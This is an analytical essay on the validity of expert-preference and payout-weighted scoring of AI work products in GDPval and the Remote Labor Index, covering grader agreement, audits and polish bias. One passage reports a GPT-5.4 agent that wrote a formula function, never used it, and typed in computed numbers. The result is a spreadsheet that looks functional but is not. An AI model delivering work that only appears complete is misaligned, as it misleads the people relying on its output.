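# Validity of expert-preference and payout-weighted scoring of AI work products

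## How AI work products are scored, and what would make a score valid

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) consist of questions with known answers. In some newer tests, researchers give the AI a task that clients or employers pay professionals to do, such as a sales forecast, a floor plan or a short advertising video, and score the finished work product, or deliverable. A floor plan has no answer key, so a human grader has to judge it, normally alongside one that a professional made for the same task. The score may be the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's deliverable, the share of deliverables that a client would accept, or the total price of the tasks completed. The researchers present these scores as evidence of how much paid work AI could do.

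In autumn 2025 two such tests gave very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reported that graders ranked 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 level with or above a professional's. About a month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 2.5% for Manus, the best AI agent it tested. An agent is a model set up to work through a task in many steps, with tools. Both figures count wins and ties against a human deliverable. The choice of model does not explain the gap, because GPT-5 won 39.0% of its GDPval comparisons, which by the paper's definition excludes ties, and scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

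### GDPval: a blind comparison by people in the same occupation

OpenAI selected 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced. Each went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the 47.6% is based on this subset. Half of the published tasks take a professional five hours or less.

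The model receives the request and reference files and produces a deliverable without being able to ask questions. A grader from the relevant occupation then reads the request and files and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For each task, the team drew three deliverables from each model and had three graders judge each one, giving nine comparisons per model on each task and 1,980 per model across the 220 tasks.

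Every comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, points out that the public leaderboard has at least two summary figures, one for wins alone and one for wins plus ties. Comparing one model's figure for wins alone with another's figure for wins plus ties is misleading.

The blinding was incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged, and they concede that a grader might have guessed the origin of some deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

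### The Remote Labor Index: would a reasonable client take it?

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built the RLI from past freelance work. They hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. After filtering and some additions from elsewhere, the final set had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest categories include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and the hours and price the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

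The agent gets the brief, the input files and an instruction not to ask questions. The grader reads the brief, studies the human deliverable and then inspects the AI's. Unlike in GDPval, the grader knows which deliverable is the AI's, because the human one serves as the reference. The graders' training also covered typical AI faults, such as unreadable text inside images. Their expectations about AI work can therefore affect their judgements.

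The grader picks one of three points on a scale:

1. The AI's deliverable satisfies the brief less well than the reference, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and it is better overall than the reference.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep personal taste out of the grading. Graders were also told to overlook any minor flaw in the AI deliverable that the human deliverable shared. Three graders judge each project independently, and the majority decides. They had up to 20 minutes per project and used 11.4 on average, partly because they could stop and fail a deliverable as soon as they found a critical flaw. The research team then rechecked every success by hand, and looked for missed successes in 50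 randomly chosen projects but found none. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that end up at 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues say they score AIs on a private set of 230 projects and publish ten more as examples, but the rates they report match whole numbers of projects out of 240, with the winning 2.5% equal to six projects.

The team excluded work that requires contact with the client (such as tutoring), collaboration with others (such as project management) or physical presence, along with work whose results take months to show or whose files a web viewer cannot display. It dropped most legal work for privacy reasons. It also dropped content writing and related categories, reasoning that AI could already do many of those projects and that they would add little information. That is a sensible choice for a test meant to track progress over years, but it lowers the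 score, because the same agents would very likely have had a higher automation rate on a sample of freelance work that included writing. The team applied this cut only to whole categories and did not remove individual projects from other categories on the ground that a model had solved them.

Because RLI projects have prices, the team could also compute a payout-weighted score, in which each completed task counts in proportion to its price. Suppose that three tasks pay $100, $100 and $1,000. Agent A completes both $100 tasks, and Agent B completes only the $1,000 task. A has the higher success rate, 67% against 33%, but B earns 83% of the $1,200 on offer and A earns 17%. The RLI results include a small reversal of this kind. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

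### Where the gap comes from

GDPval and the RLI differ in many ways, and neither team scored the same deliverables with both procedures, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes to the gap between their results. Some explanations still seem better than others.

Task length looks like a weak explanation for the gap between GDPval and RLI results. RLI projects take people longer, and on GDPval the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) sorted RLI projects by the hours the professional had needed and found that newer models succeeded on long projects about as often as on short ones, or slightly more often. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person but still beyond an agent, and an agent can finish in minutes some coding that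 would take a person an afternoon.

The grading rule probably also explains little, at least for the 2025 results, because many of the AI deliverables had flaws that would lose under almost any rule, whether or not the grading was blind. RLI graders found that 35.7% of the deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. Some videos were eight seconds long when the client wanted eight minutes.

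The remaining possible explanation for the gap is the kind of work each benchmark tests. The few successes on the RLI were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Agents often failed when they had to look at, listen to or play their own product to find out whether it worked, as in architecture and game development. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as writing, web search and administrative work shared across many professions. That understates the variety of GDPval's files but is a fair description of most of its tasks. Much of what GDPval measures is therefore close to work the RLI excluded. If this explanation is right, GDPval's 47.6% and the RLI's 2.5% are mainly scores on different kinds of work, and neither corrects the other.

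### Scores in 2026

Both scores have risen since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports GDPval scores, counting ties, of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Later announcements used other measures. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 9 July, omits the GDPval win rate and lists Elo ratings on a variant, GDPval-AA v2. Elo turns many pairwise results into one number per competitor. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748. Such ratings rank models against each other, but they don't show how a model compares with a professional unless the professional is rated too. The RLI's Elo scores include a human baseline, set at 1,000; Manus, the leader in 2025, scored 509. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with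 longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Because the tasks are different, that gain can't be compared with the earlier GDPval results, which reached 84.9%.

The best automation rate on the RLI rose from 2.5% to 4.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6, and then to 15.8% in July 2026, with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% on 6 July, but by 23 July the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* showed 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the 16.1% figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the team could evaluate the others. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would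 have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models. The 2026 agents had better tools and bigger budgets than those of 2025, so the models themselves account for only part of the rise.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI. If OpenAI's 2026 GDPval figure uses the same sort of comparison as its 2025 one, the gap between scores on the two tests has grown, in percentage points, since they came out in autumn 2025.

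### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another grader makes it. Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. If a panel of graders all favoured the longer report, their score would be reliable, but it would be a poor measure of quality because it would mostly measure length. GDPval reports 71% agreement and the RLI reports 94.4% for its automation rate, but these figures are not comparable as they stand.

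Validity is a property of an interpretation of test scores, not of the test itself. In the usual example from educational testing, a reading test can be a sound measure of how well applicants read but a bad guide to which of them will make good managers. A claim that GDPval is "valid" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an interpretation. "In 47.6% of blind comparisons on these 220 tasks, graders ranked Claude's deliverable no lower than the professional's" is close to a plain description and needs little support beyond accurate records. "Claude works about as well as a professional" is a much stronger claim and needs evidence about the graders, the tasks and the professionals. "Claude could take over half of this work" needs still more evidence.

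Psychologists speak of construct validity when they want to measure a construct, something no one can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Professional competence is also a construct. Bean and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers had defined what they were measuring, chosen tasks and computed scores. These weaknesses undermined the researchers' claims.

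More recently, Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) asks why AI keeps beating benchmarks while its effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly. It criticises three practices. Benchmark makers often calibrate tests to what earlier AI could do rather than to human performance, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models to the test.

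GDPval and the RLI do well on the first two counts. Both measure against a professional's deliverable, and both use human graders, despite the expense, for work that has no answer key. The RLI's removal of content writing is a partial lapse because it adjusts the sample to what AI could already do. The two differ in their protection against training to the test. The RLI keeps 230 projects private, while OpenAI has published the requests and reference files of the 220 GDPval tasks behind the 2025 scores and trains some of the models it ranks. This is not evidence that anyone trained on the tasks, but it leaves the 84.9% figure less protected against that possibility.

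### Three interpretations of the same score

People who quote these scores tend to interpret them as measuring the quality of the AI's output, the economic value of that output, or the ability of AI to work without people. Evidence for one interpretation does not automatically support the others.

**Quality of the output** is what graders assess most directly. Concluding that AI deliverables are as good as professional ones requires graders who notice the faults that matter, human deliverables that represent decent professional work, and tasks that resemble the occupation. GDPval has some evidence on the last point, since experts rated its 220 tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness. But those tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks, or about 14%, in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. A good score is evidence about the sampled tasks, and extending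 it to what accountants or lawyers do in general assumes that the rest of their work is similar.

In the RLI, the same freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the human deliverable used as the reference, so the reference never reflects a misunderstanding of the client. Freelancers also chose which of their own samples to sell, and probably few chose their worst. Both facts suggest that the RLI's human standard is somewhat higher than that of ordinary freelance work, though nobody has measured by how much.

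**Economic value** requires something that neither a preference nor an acceptance rate contains, which is the cost of using the output. Patwardhan and colleagues provide a simple model of it. An expert lets the AI try once, checks the result and, if it is not good enough, does the task from scratch. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the AI needs, R the time for the check, H the time an unaided expert needs, and w the win rate, which stands in for the chance that the output is usable. On the 220 tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 needed only about four and a half minutes, 90 times less than the expert. With its win rate of 39.0% the expected time is roughly 4.5 + 109 + 246, or 360 minutes, and the 90-fold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.12. For GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of its comparisons, the factor is 0.87: the expert would have finished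 sooner without it.

Under this formula, using the AI saves time only if w is larger than (M + R) / H, which here is about 28%. Even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because the check still takes 109 minutes. The formula understates the time saved if a losing deliverable needs only a small repair. It may also overstate the benefit because, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, it leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields can cost far more than the task was worth. The same win rate can therefore mean a large saving, a small one or a loss, depending on how long checking takes and how bad the errors are.

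**Ability to work without people** is what the phrase "automation rate" suggests, and this interpretation needs the strongest evidence. In GDPval, people do part of the job before the model starts by defining the task, gathering the files and writing out the context. To test how much this preparation matters, the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, omitting details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. Although the direction of the effect is clear, its size does not carry over to the published scores because the experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks.

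The RLI comes closer to testing unaided work, because the agent has to carry a whole project from brief to finished files. But here too, researchers cleaned the briefs, asked the freelancers for missing material, and excluded every project that requires consulting the client along the way. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore score 100% on the RLI and still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work it leaves out.

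Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own jobs. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that the organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools much as employees do. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. Epoch scored the work against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, so the average means that the two models met about two-thirds of what Epoch asks of its own staff, not that they finished two-thirds of the jobs.

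## How far graders agree and what disagreement does to a score

Experts who grade the same deliverable often reach different verdicts. Two graders agree about 71% of the time on GDPval and 94.4% of the time on the RLI. Most of this gap arises because RLI graders fail almost everything, and graders who do that will agree almost all the time even if they notice completely different faults. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the RLI's grading is more reliable.

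### Agreement on GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give the scores H1 and H2 to the same deliverable, their agreement is

1 − |H1 − H2|

Matching verdicts from two graders count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or a loss as 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of graders for each deliverable, then over deliverables, agreement was 70.8%. The team wanted to compare an automated grader with this figure, so they left out the 12 tasks, out of 220, that it could not grade reliably.

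Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Two graders who tossed coins and never called a tie would agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement is the distance the graders covered between that level and perfect agreement, as a share of the whole distance:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.42

A value of 0 means that graders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

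The 0.42 is probably a little too high. Ties barely affect it. If 14% of verdicts were ties and the rest split evenly, chance agreement would be 51% instead of 50%. But the models in the 2025 paper lost more often than they won, which makes chance agreement more likely. If graders preferred the model 35% of the time, with no ties, two independent graders would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and the corrected figure would drop to about 0.36.

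Patwardhan and colleagues did not publish a chance-corrected figure. They consider the usual statistics, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, less suitable because their scores are ordered (loss, tie, win). This reason is weak because both statistics have versions for ordered scores. A correction would also have helped interpret their finding that graders agreed most about the weakest models. They explain this finding by saying that weak deliverables are easier to tell from human ones and less likely to win, but chance also raises agreement. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, ties excluded, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time.

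Another result in the same paper supports the 70.8% agreement rate. The team took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert rejected the premise and judged GPT-5's deliverable the better one. Although these experts answered a differently worded question, 23% is close to the rate we would expect from the original graders' disagreement. If graders split on 29.2% of comparisons, then in half of those, or 14.6% of all comparisons, the first grader sides with the human and the second with the model. GPT-5 failed to win 61% of its comparisons, so, ignoring ties, a second grader would reverse about 24% of its losses (14.6/61).

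### Agreement on the RLI when almost everything fails

On the RLI, the grader's main decision is whether a deliverable passes or fails. If graders pass a share p of deliverables, two independent graders will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The best agent in 2025 passed 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each passed projects at random at that rate would agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the 94.4% that Mazeika and colleagues observed. Chance-corrected agreement would therefore be −0.15, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

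They were not, and the flaw in this calculation is easy to find. The 2.5% is a final score, after a majority vote of three graders and an audit, while the correction needs the rate at which individual graders passed deliverables. That rate must have been higher. Whenever two graders disagree, one of them has passed the deliverable. If 5.6% of pairs disagreed, passes made up at least half of that, or 2.8%, of all the grades in the sample. How much higher the rate was makes a great difference:

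| Share of individual grades that are passes | Agreement expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement, if graders agree 94.4% of the time | Probability that a second grader confirms a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 | 82% |
| 41.3% | 51.5% | 0.88 | 93% |

The last column shows that at a pass rate of 3%, a second grader would almost never confirm a pass, and the graders would agree only about what to fail. At 5%, the RLI's graders would be about as reliable as GDPval's. The 94.4% agreement rate is consistent with both cases. The team could settle which is right by publishing the share of individual grades that were passes, before the vote and the audit, in the sample that produced the 94.4%. A count of how many deliverables got zero, one, two or three passes would be even better.

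The two lower rows use Claude Fable 5's score of 15.8% from July 2026 and a much higher score from November 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Anthropic's published comparisons from November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at roughly 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. At such rates, 94.4% agreement would be excellent, but nobody has shown that graders still agree that often. The Center for AI Safety published the July scores without a new human agreement figure, and Scale Labs printed the old 94.4% on the same page as the new scores.

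Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested more experienced graders and more time as remedies. Raw agreement could fall while chance-corrected agreement rose. If graders passed 41.3% of deliverables and agreed 80% of the time, their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.59, well above the 0.41 for graders who agreed 94.4% of the time at a pass rate of 5%.

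The team also revised the grading instructions and checked the graders' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. The final version of the instructions reached 94.4%. Such revision can improve grading, for example by settling how to treat a flaw that the human deliverable shares, but it can also raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. A rule that any unreadable text in an image means failure would make graders agree more often, whether or not clients would reject the image, and graders told to fail everything would agree 100% of the time. The 85% target was also low, because independent graders would reach it by chance if they passed fewer than about 8% of deliverables.

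### Agreement between two AI deliverables

The RLI's other kind of comparison gives a better idea of how consistent its graders are, because its results vary more. To compute Elo ratings, the team showed graders two AI deliverables for the same project, with the human deliverable as a reference. Graders decided which AI deliverable was closer to being acceptable or, if both were acceptable, which was better overall. They could also call the two equal.

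On these comparisons, graders gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one grader picked a winner and the other saw no difference. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33%, which assumes that all three verdicts are equally common. Under that assumption, chance-corrected agreement is about 0.36.

They also conclude from the 5.9% that graders nearly always agree on the direction. If the three verdicts were equally common, independent graders would contradict each other 22% of the time, so these graders did much better than chance. However, graders who often called ties would also rarely contradict each other, and the paper does not give the share of ties.

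These figures can be compared only roughly with GDPval's, because GDPval sets AI work against human work and the RLI here sets AI work against AI work. GDPval's formula counts a tie against a win as half an agreement, so the RLI's graders score 56.9% plus half of 37.2%, or 75.5%, against 70.8% for GDPval's. If each verdict is equally common, chance agreement is 55.6%, and the RLI's score corrected for chance is 0.45, against GDPval's 0.42. Graders on the two tests seem to agree about equally well when they have to choose between two deliverables without knowing that one of them almost always loses. The RLI's apparent advantage comes from its pass-or-fail question, which was easy in 2025 because most of the work was so poor.

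### The RLI's audits

Graders can agree and still be wrong, so the RLI's audits matter too. The RLI rechecked every deliverable that graders had passed, but it checked only 50 deliverables for successes they had missed.

Checking passes most thoroughly made sense in 2025 because real successes were rare, and in that situation even a few false passes can dominate the score. If graders wrongly passed 2% of bad deliverables, an agent that never succeeded would score 2%, almost as much as the best agent did. The majority vote also helps, because if three graders each wrongly passed 2% of bad deliverables independently, two or more of them would pass the same bad deliverable only about once in 800 cases.

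The sample of 50 is much weaker evidence. If graders had wrongly failed a share r of deliverables, the chance of finding no such case among 50 would be (1 − r)^50. This chance falls to 5% when r is 5.8%, so the audit rules out only rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence. That bound is more than twice the winning score of 2.5%. If it applied to the best agent, its true success rate could have been as high as about 8%. Nothing suggests that graders missed so many successes, and the most likely number is much lower. But the team would have needed 119 cases without a mistake to bring the bound below 2.5%.

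Members of the research team did both checks. They could catch a grader who had overlooked a file or misread the brief. They were less likely to notice if the graders' standard of judgement was too harsh or lenient, because the graders had learned it from the team's own training materials.

As scores rise, wrongly passed work takes more effort to catch, and wrongly failed work distorts the score more. An agent scoring 41.3% passes about 99 of the 240 projects, and rechecking them all takes far more work than rechecking the six that the best agent passed in 2025. If graders failed one in ten of the deliverables that deserved to pass, a true rate of 46% would appear as 41%. In 2025, the same error rate would have lowered the best agent's count by less than one project.

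The audits also don't account for chance in which projects were included in the test. Scale Labs says on its leaderboard that there is no confidence interval for the automation rate. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample gives a rough interval of about 1% to 5% for the score of 2.5%, and about 12% to 21% for the score of 15.8%. These ranges assume that every verdict is correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

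### How random errors change a win rate

In GDPval, graders' mistakes have a more systematic effect. Suppose that in every comparison one deliverable really is better, that there are no ties, and that each grader picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of the others. The AI can then win in two ways. Its deliverable is better and the grader notices, or its deliverable is worse and the grader makes a mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives

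observed = (1 − e) × true + e × (1 − true) = e + (1 − 2e) × true

If graders make no errors, the observed win rate equals the true one. If their error rate, e, is 0.5, their choices are random and every model wins half the time. Error rates between 0 and 0.5 move every win rate towards 50%. Errors raise a weak model's win rate because it has more losses that can be mistaken for wins than wins that can be mistaken for losses. They lower a strong model's win rate for the opposite reason.

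The agreement figure gives an estimate of e. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.708

and e is about 0.18. A model that never produced the better deliverable would then still win 18% of its comparisons, and a model that always did so would win only 82%. Differences between models would shrink to just under two-thirds of their true size, although the ranking would stay the same.

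The correction makes almost no difference to scores near 50%, such as Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% with ties counted. It matters more for GPT-5, whose observed 39.0%, ties excluded, would correspond to a true win rate of 33%. In Patwardhan and colleagues' time-saving formula, that would reduce the expert's speed-up from a factor of 1.12 to 1.05, leaving less than half of an already small saving.

But the model is too simple. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, below the model's minimum of 18%. That rate excludes ties, which the model doesn't account for. If another 11% of GPT-4o's comparisons were ties and each counted as half a win, GPT-4o would just reach 18%. Even then, the model would imply that GPT-4o never produced the better deliverable. GPT-5.5's 2026 score of 84.9% is above the model's maximum of 82%, but this is weaker evidence against the model because the score counts ties as successes.

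The variation in agreement between models provides better evidence. The formula (1 − e)² + e² depends only on the error rate e, not on the win rate, so if graders made mistakes equally often in every comparison, they would agree equally often about every model. They agreed most about the weakest models, so their error rate must depend on what they are comparing. It is presumably low when one deliverable is obviously bad and high when the two are close in quality.

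The simple correction is unsafe when graders' error rates vary between tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have an obvious winner, which graders get wrong 5% of the time, and the other half are close calls, which they get wrong 40% of the time. Two graders would agree 71% of the time overall, as on GDPval. A model that should lose all the obvious cases and win half of the close ones has a true win rate of 25%, but graders would report 27.5%. Correcting that figure with a single error rate (e = 0.18) gives 15%, which is much further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Random error does pull win rates towards 50%, but the average agreement rate isn't enough to work out how far it has moved a particular score.

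### Mistakes or differences in taste

The error model also assumes that every comparison has a right answer. But two experienced consultants may read the same pair of reports with equal care and still disagree, because one wants a short memo that leads with the recommendation and the other wants to see the full analysis. If most disagreement is of this kind, there is no error to correct, and GDPval's win rate of 39.0% is simply the share of expert verdicts that favour the AI.

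Agreement statistics cannot distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, because both can produce the same agreement rate. If 82% of experts choose one deliverable and 18% choose the other, two experts picked at random will agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). That 18% could be the graders' error rate or the share of experts who prefer the other deliverable.

The choice between these interpretations matters most for high scores, which are now common. If a model wins 80% of its comparisons, with no ties, and all disagreement is random error at a rate of 0.18, the model's work is really better about 97% of the time. If the disagreement is all taste, one expert verdict in five reflects a real preference for the human's work, and an employer who switches to the AI will regularly disappoint some clients.

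*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a partial solution. Its framework is mainly for assessing automated graders, but it also works for human ones. It uses a statistical model to predict each grade from the grader, the AI that produced the work and the task, rather than reducing all the grades to one agreement figure. The model can also include a term for each combination of grader and task. Researchers can then see whether some graders are always stricter than others, whether some tasks always get low scores, and whether particular graders score particular tasks differently from the rest.

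Dubois and colleagues give an example in which Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest that the grades were worthless. Their analysis traced most of the disagreement to human graders scoring higher than automated ones by a constant amount. When they adjusted for each grader's usual strictness and recalculated, alpha rose substantially. They used simulated data, so the example demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about how real graders behave.

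An analysis like this could be useful for both benchmarks. The RLI may have strict graders who pass almost nothing and lenient ones who pass far more, and with only three graders per project, an agent's score would depend partly on who judged its work. GDPval may have graders who consistently prefer a certain style. But if each grader sees each comparison only once, the analysis can't distinguish a stable personal preference from a one-off mistake. The most direct way to separate them is to give some graders the same pair again after a few weeks. Graders who reverse themselves were making errors or had no firm view, while those who repeat a minority verdict probably hold a different standard. Researchers could also show graders the faults their colleagues found and count how many change their minds. Neither team reports having run either test.

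The graders' stated reasons suggest that they disagree partly because of mistakes and partly because of taste. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted experts' written reasons for preferring the human deliverable. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. An expert who overlooks a missing file or a wrong total has made a mistake, and would probably admit it. Formatting is more often a matter of taste, at least once a document is readable. It therefore seems better to report a GDPval win rate as a share of expert verdicts than to convert it into an estimate of how often the AI's work is "really" better.

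### What more graders can and cannot repair

Hiring more graders can help when graders disagree, but how much it helps depends on how researchers combine the verdicts. GDPval averages them, while the RLI takes a majority vote.

Averaging more graders' votes makes a win rate more precise but does not remove the bias towards 50% that grader errors cause. If every grader errs 18% of the time, about 18% of the votes will be wrong even with a thousand graders. Taking the majority vote on each comparison reduces the bias. If errors are independent at that rate, a majority of three is wrong about 9% of the time and a majority of five about 4%.

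If graders disagree because their tastes differ, however, a majority vote distorts the result. Suppose 40% of experts would prefer the AI's deliverable on every task. Averaging their votes gives the correct score of 40%. A majority vote gives 35% with a panel of three and almost 0% with a very large panel, because the AI's supporters are outvoted almost every time. Similarly, an RLI deliverable that 30% of reasonable clients would accept has only a 22% chance of passing a panel of three.

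Adding graders does not correct mistakes that they all make. If three accountants overlook the same broken formula because the spreadsheet looks finished, their unanimous vote is wrong but still raises the agreement figure. A shared preference for polish would have the same effect. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) points out that little is known about how experts make these comparisons. In particular, Brand and Burnham do not know what the benchmark teams do to make graders think like a paying customer instead of judging superficial features. They add that neither benchmark's developers have stated how many graders they used in later evaluations, so readers cannot assume that the 2026 scores had the same protection against random error as those of 2025.

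Extra graders also cannot make up for a small number of tasks. Each GDPval win rate in the 2025 paper averages 1,980 comparisons. If these were independent, a score of 47.6% would be uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. But each task supplies nine of the comparisons. If all nine always had the same result, there would in effect be only 220 observations, and the uncertainty would be nearly 7 points. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two figures, and only adding tasks can reduce it much.

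Experts disagreed unusually badly in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for the company AIPOCH, tested whether a package of medical research instructions and tools from the company's own collection improves the work of AI agents. Six AI models planned and carried out an analysis of gene activity in lung cancer to predict which patients respond to immunotherapy. They produced 21 outputs, 12 with the package and 9 without it. Two experts, who did not know which outputs were made with the package, rated all of them on a scale from 1 to 7.

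The outputs made with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average than the others (5.50 versus 5.11), but the two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. Yao and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the outputs. It normally lies between 0 and 1 but can be negative in small samples. It was −0.15 for a single expert's rating of overall quality and −0.36 for the average of the two experts' ratings.

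Averaging normally makes ratings more reliable. If one grader's reliability is r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader's reliability is 0.42, roughly GDPval's level, averaging two graders would raise it to 0.59 and averaging three would raise it to 0.68. If it is zero or below, averaging more graders would not improve it.

The negative figures make the experts' disagreement look worse than it was, since a gap of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale is fairly small. As Yao and colleagues explain, the intraclass correlation can fall below zero when the outputs are all of similar quality, because there is then little real variation to measure. The same problem arose on the RLI in 2025, where nearly all the deliverables failed. In both cases, the graders may have been right that the work was much alike, but the statistics cannot show whether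 they would have recognised a real difference.

The comparison of 0.67 with 0.39 also does not prove that the package made no difference, since individual disagreements partly cancel out over 21 outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is a better guide. It runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have helped considerably or not at all, and the authors rightly call the result exploratory. More experts would have narrowed that range somewhat, but they could not have shown whether the package would help with a different research task, because all 21 outputs were attempts at the same one.

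## Whether graders reward polish over substance

Adding graders cannot correct a preference for polish that they all share. This is a particular worry with AI because language models produce fluent, tidy documents whether or not the work is sound. Experts do overlook serious faults that take careful checking to find. There is much less evidence that polish alone wins them over, and in 2025 one leading model lost mainly because of bad formatting.

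### When a preference for polish is a bias

Graders can be right to reward polish, because clients pay for polish as well as substance. They are biased toward it only if presentation affects their verdict more than it affects the work's usefulness to the client.

Imagine a plain and a polished version of the same AI deliverable, with identical content. Suppose that replacing the plain version with the polished one raises the share of graders who prefer it to the professional's deliverable by G percentage points. Suppose it also raises the share of clients who would prefer it, after putting both deliverables to use, by C points. The bias is then

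G − C

C can be large for a slide deck because layout is part of the job. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on the work of junior investment bankers, describes a deck that used Netflix's red as a main accent colour instead of the bank's standard blue. A banker would have to recolour it before showing it to a client. If good design raises both G and C by 20 points, there is no bias.

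A financial model is a spreadsheet in which a banker can change an assumption, such as the purchase price, and see the results update. Lau and colleagues asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to model Datadog's possible purchase of PagerDuty under three financing plans. The agent wrote a function for inserting formulas but never used it. Instead, it did the arithmetic in a separate program and entered only the resulting numbers, so a banker who changed the purchase price would not have seen the results update. Neat columns add almost nothing to the value of such a file, so if they raised graders' approval by 20 points, nearly all of that increase would be bias.

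Graders can overlook faults without being biased toward polish. A grader who misses typed-in numbers equally often in well-formatted and badly formatted spreadsheets has a G of zero, yet still gives the AI too much credit. That grader needs more time or a reminder to check the formulas, and removing the formatting would not help.

### The argument that preference overstates AI work

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

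1. Graders notice faults on the surface sooner than faults underneath.
2. AI deliverables are better on the surface than underneath.
3. So graders' preferences overstate what AI deliverables are worth.

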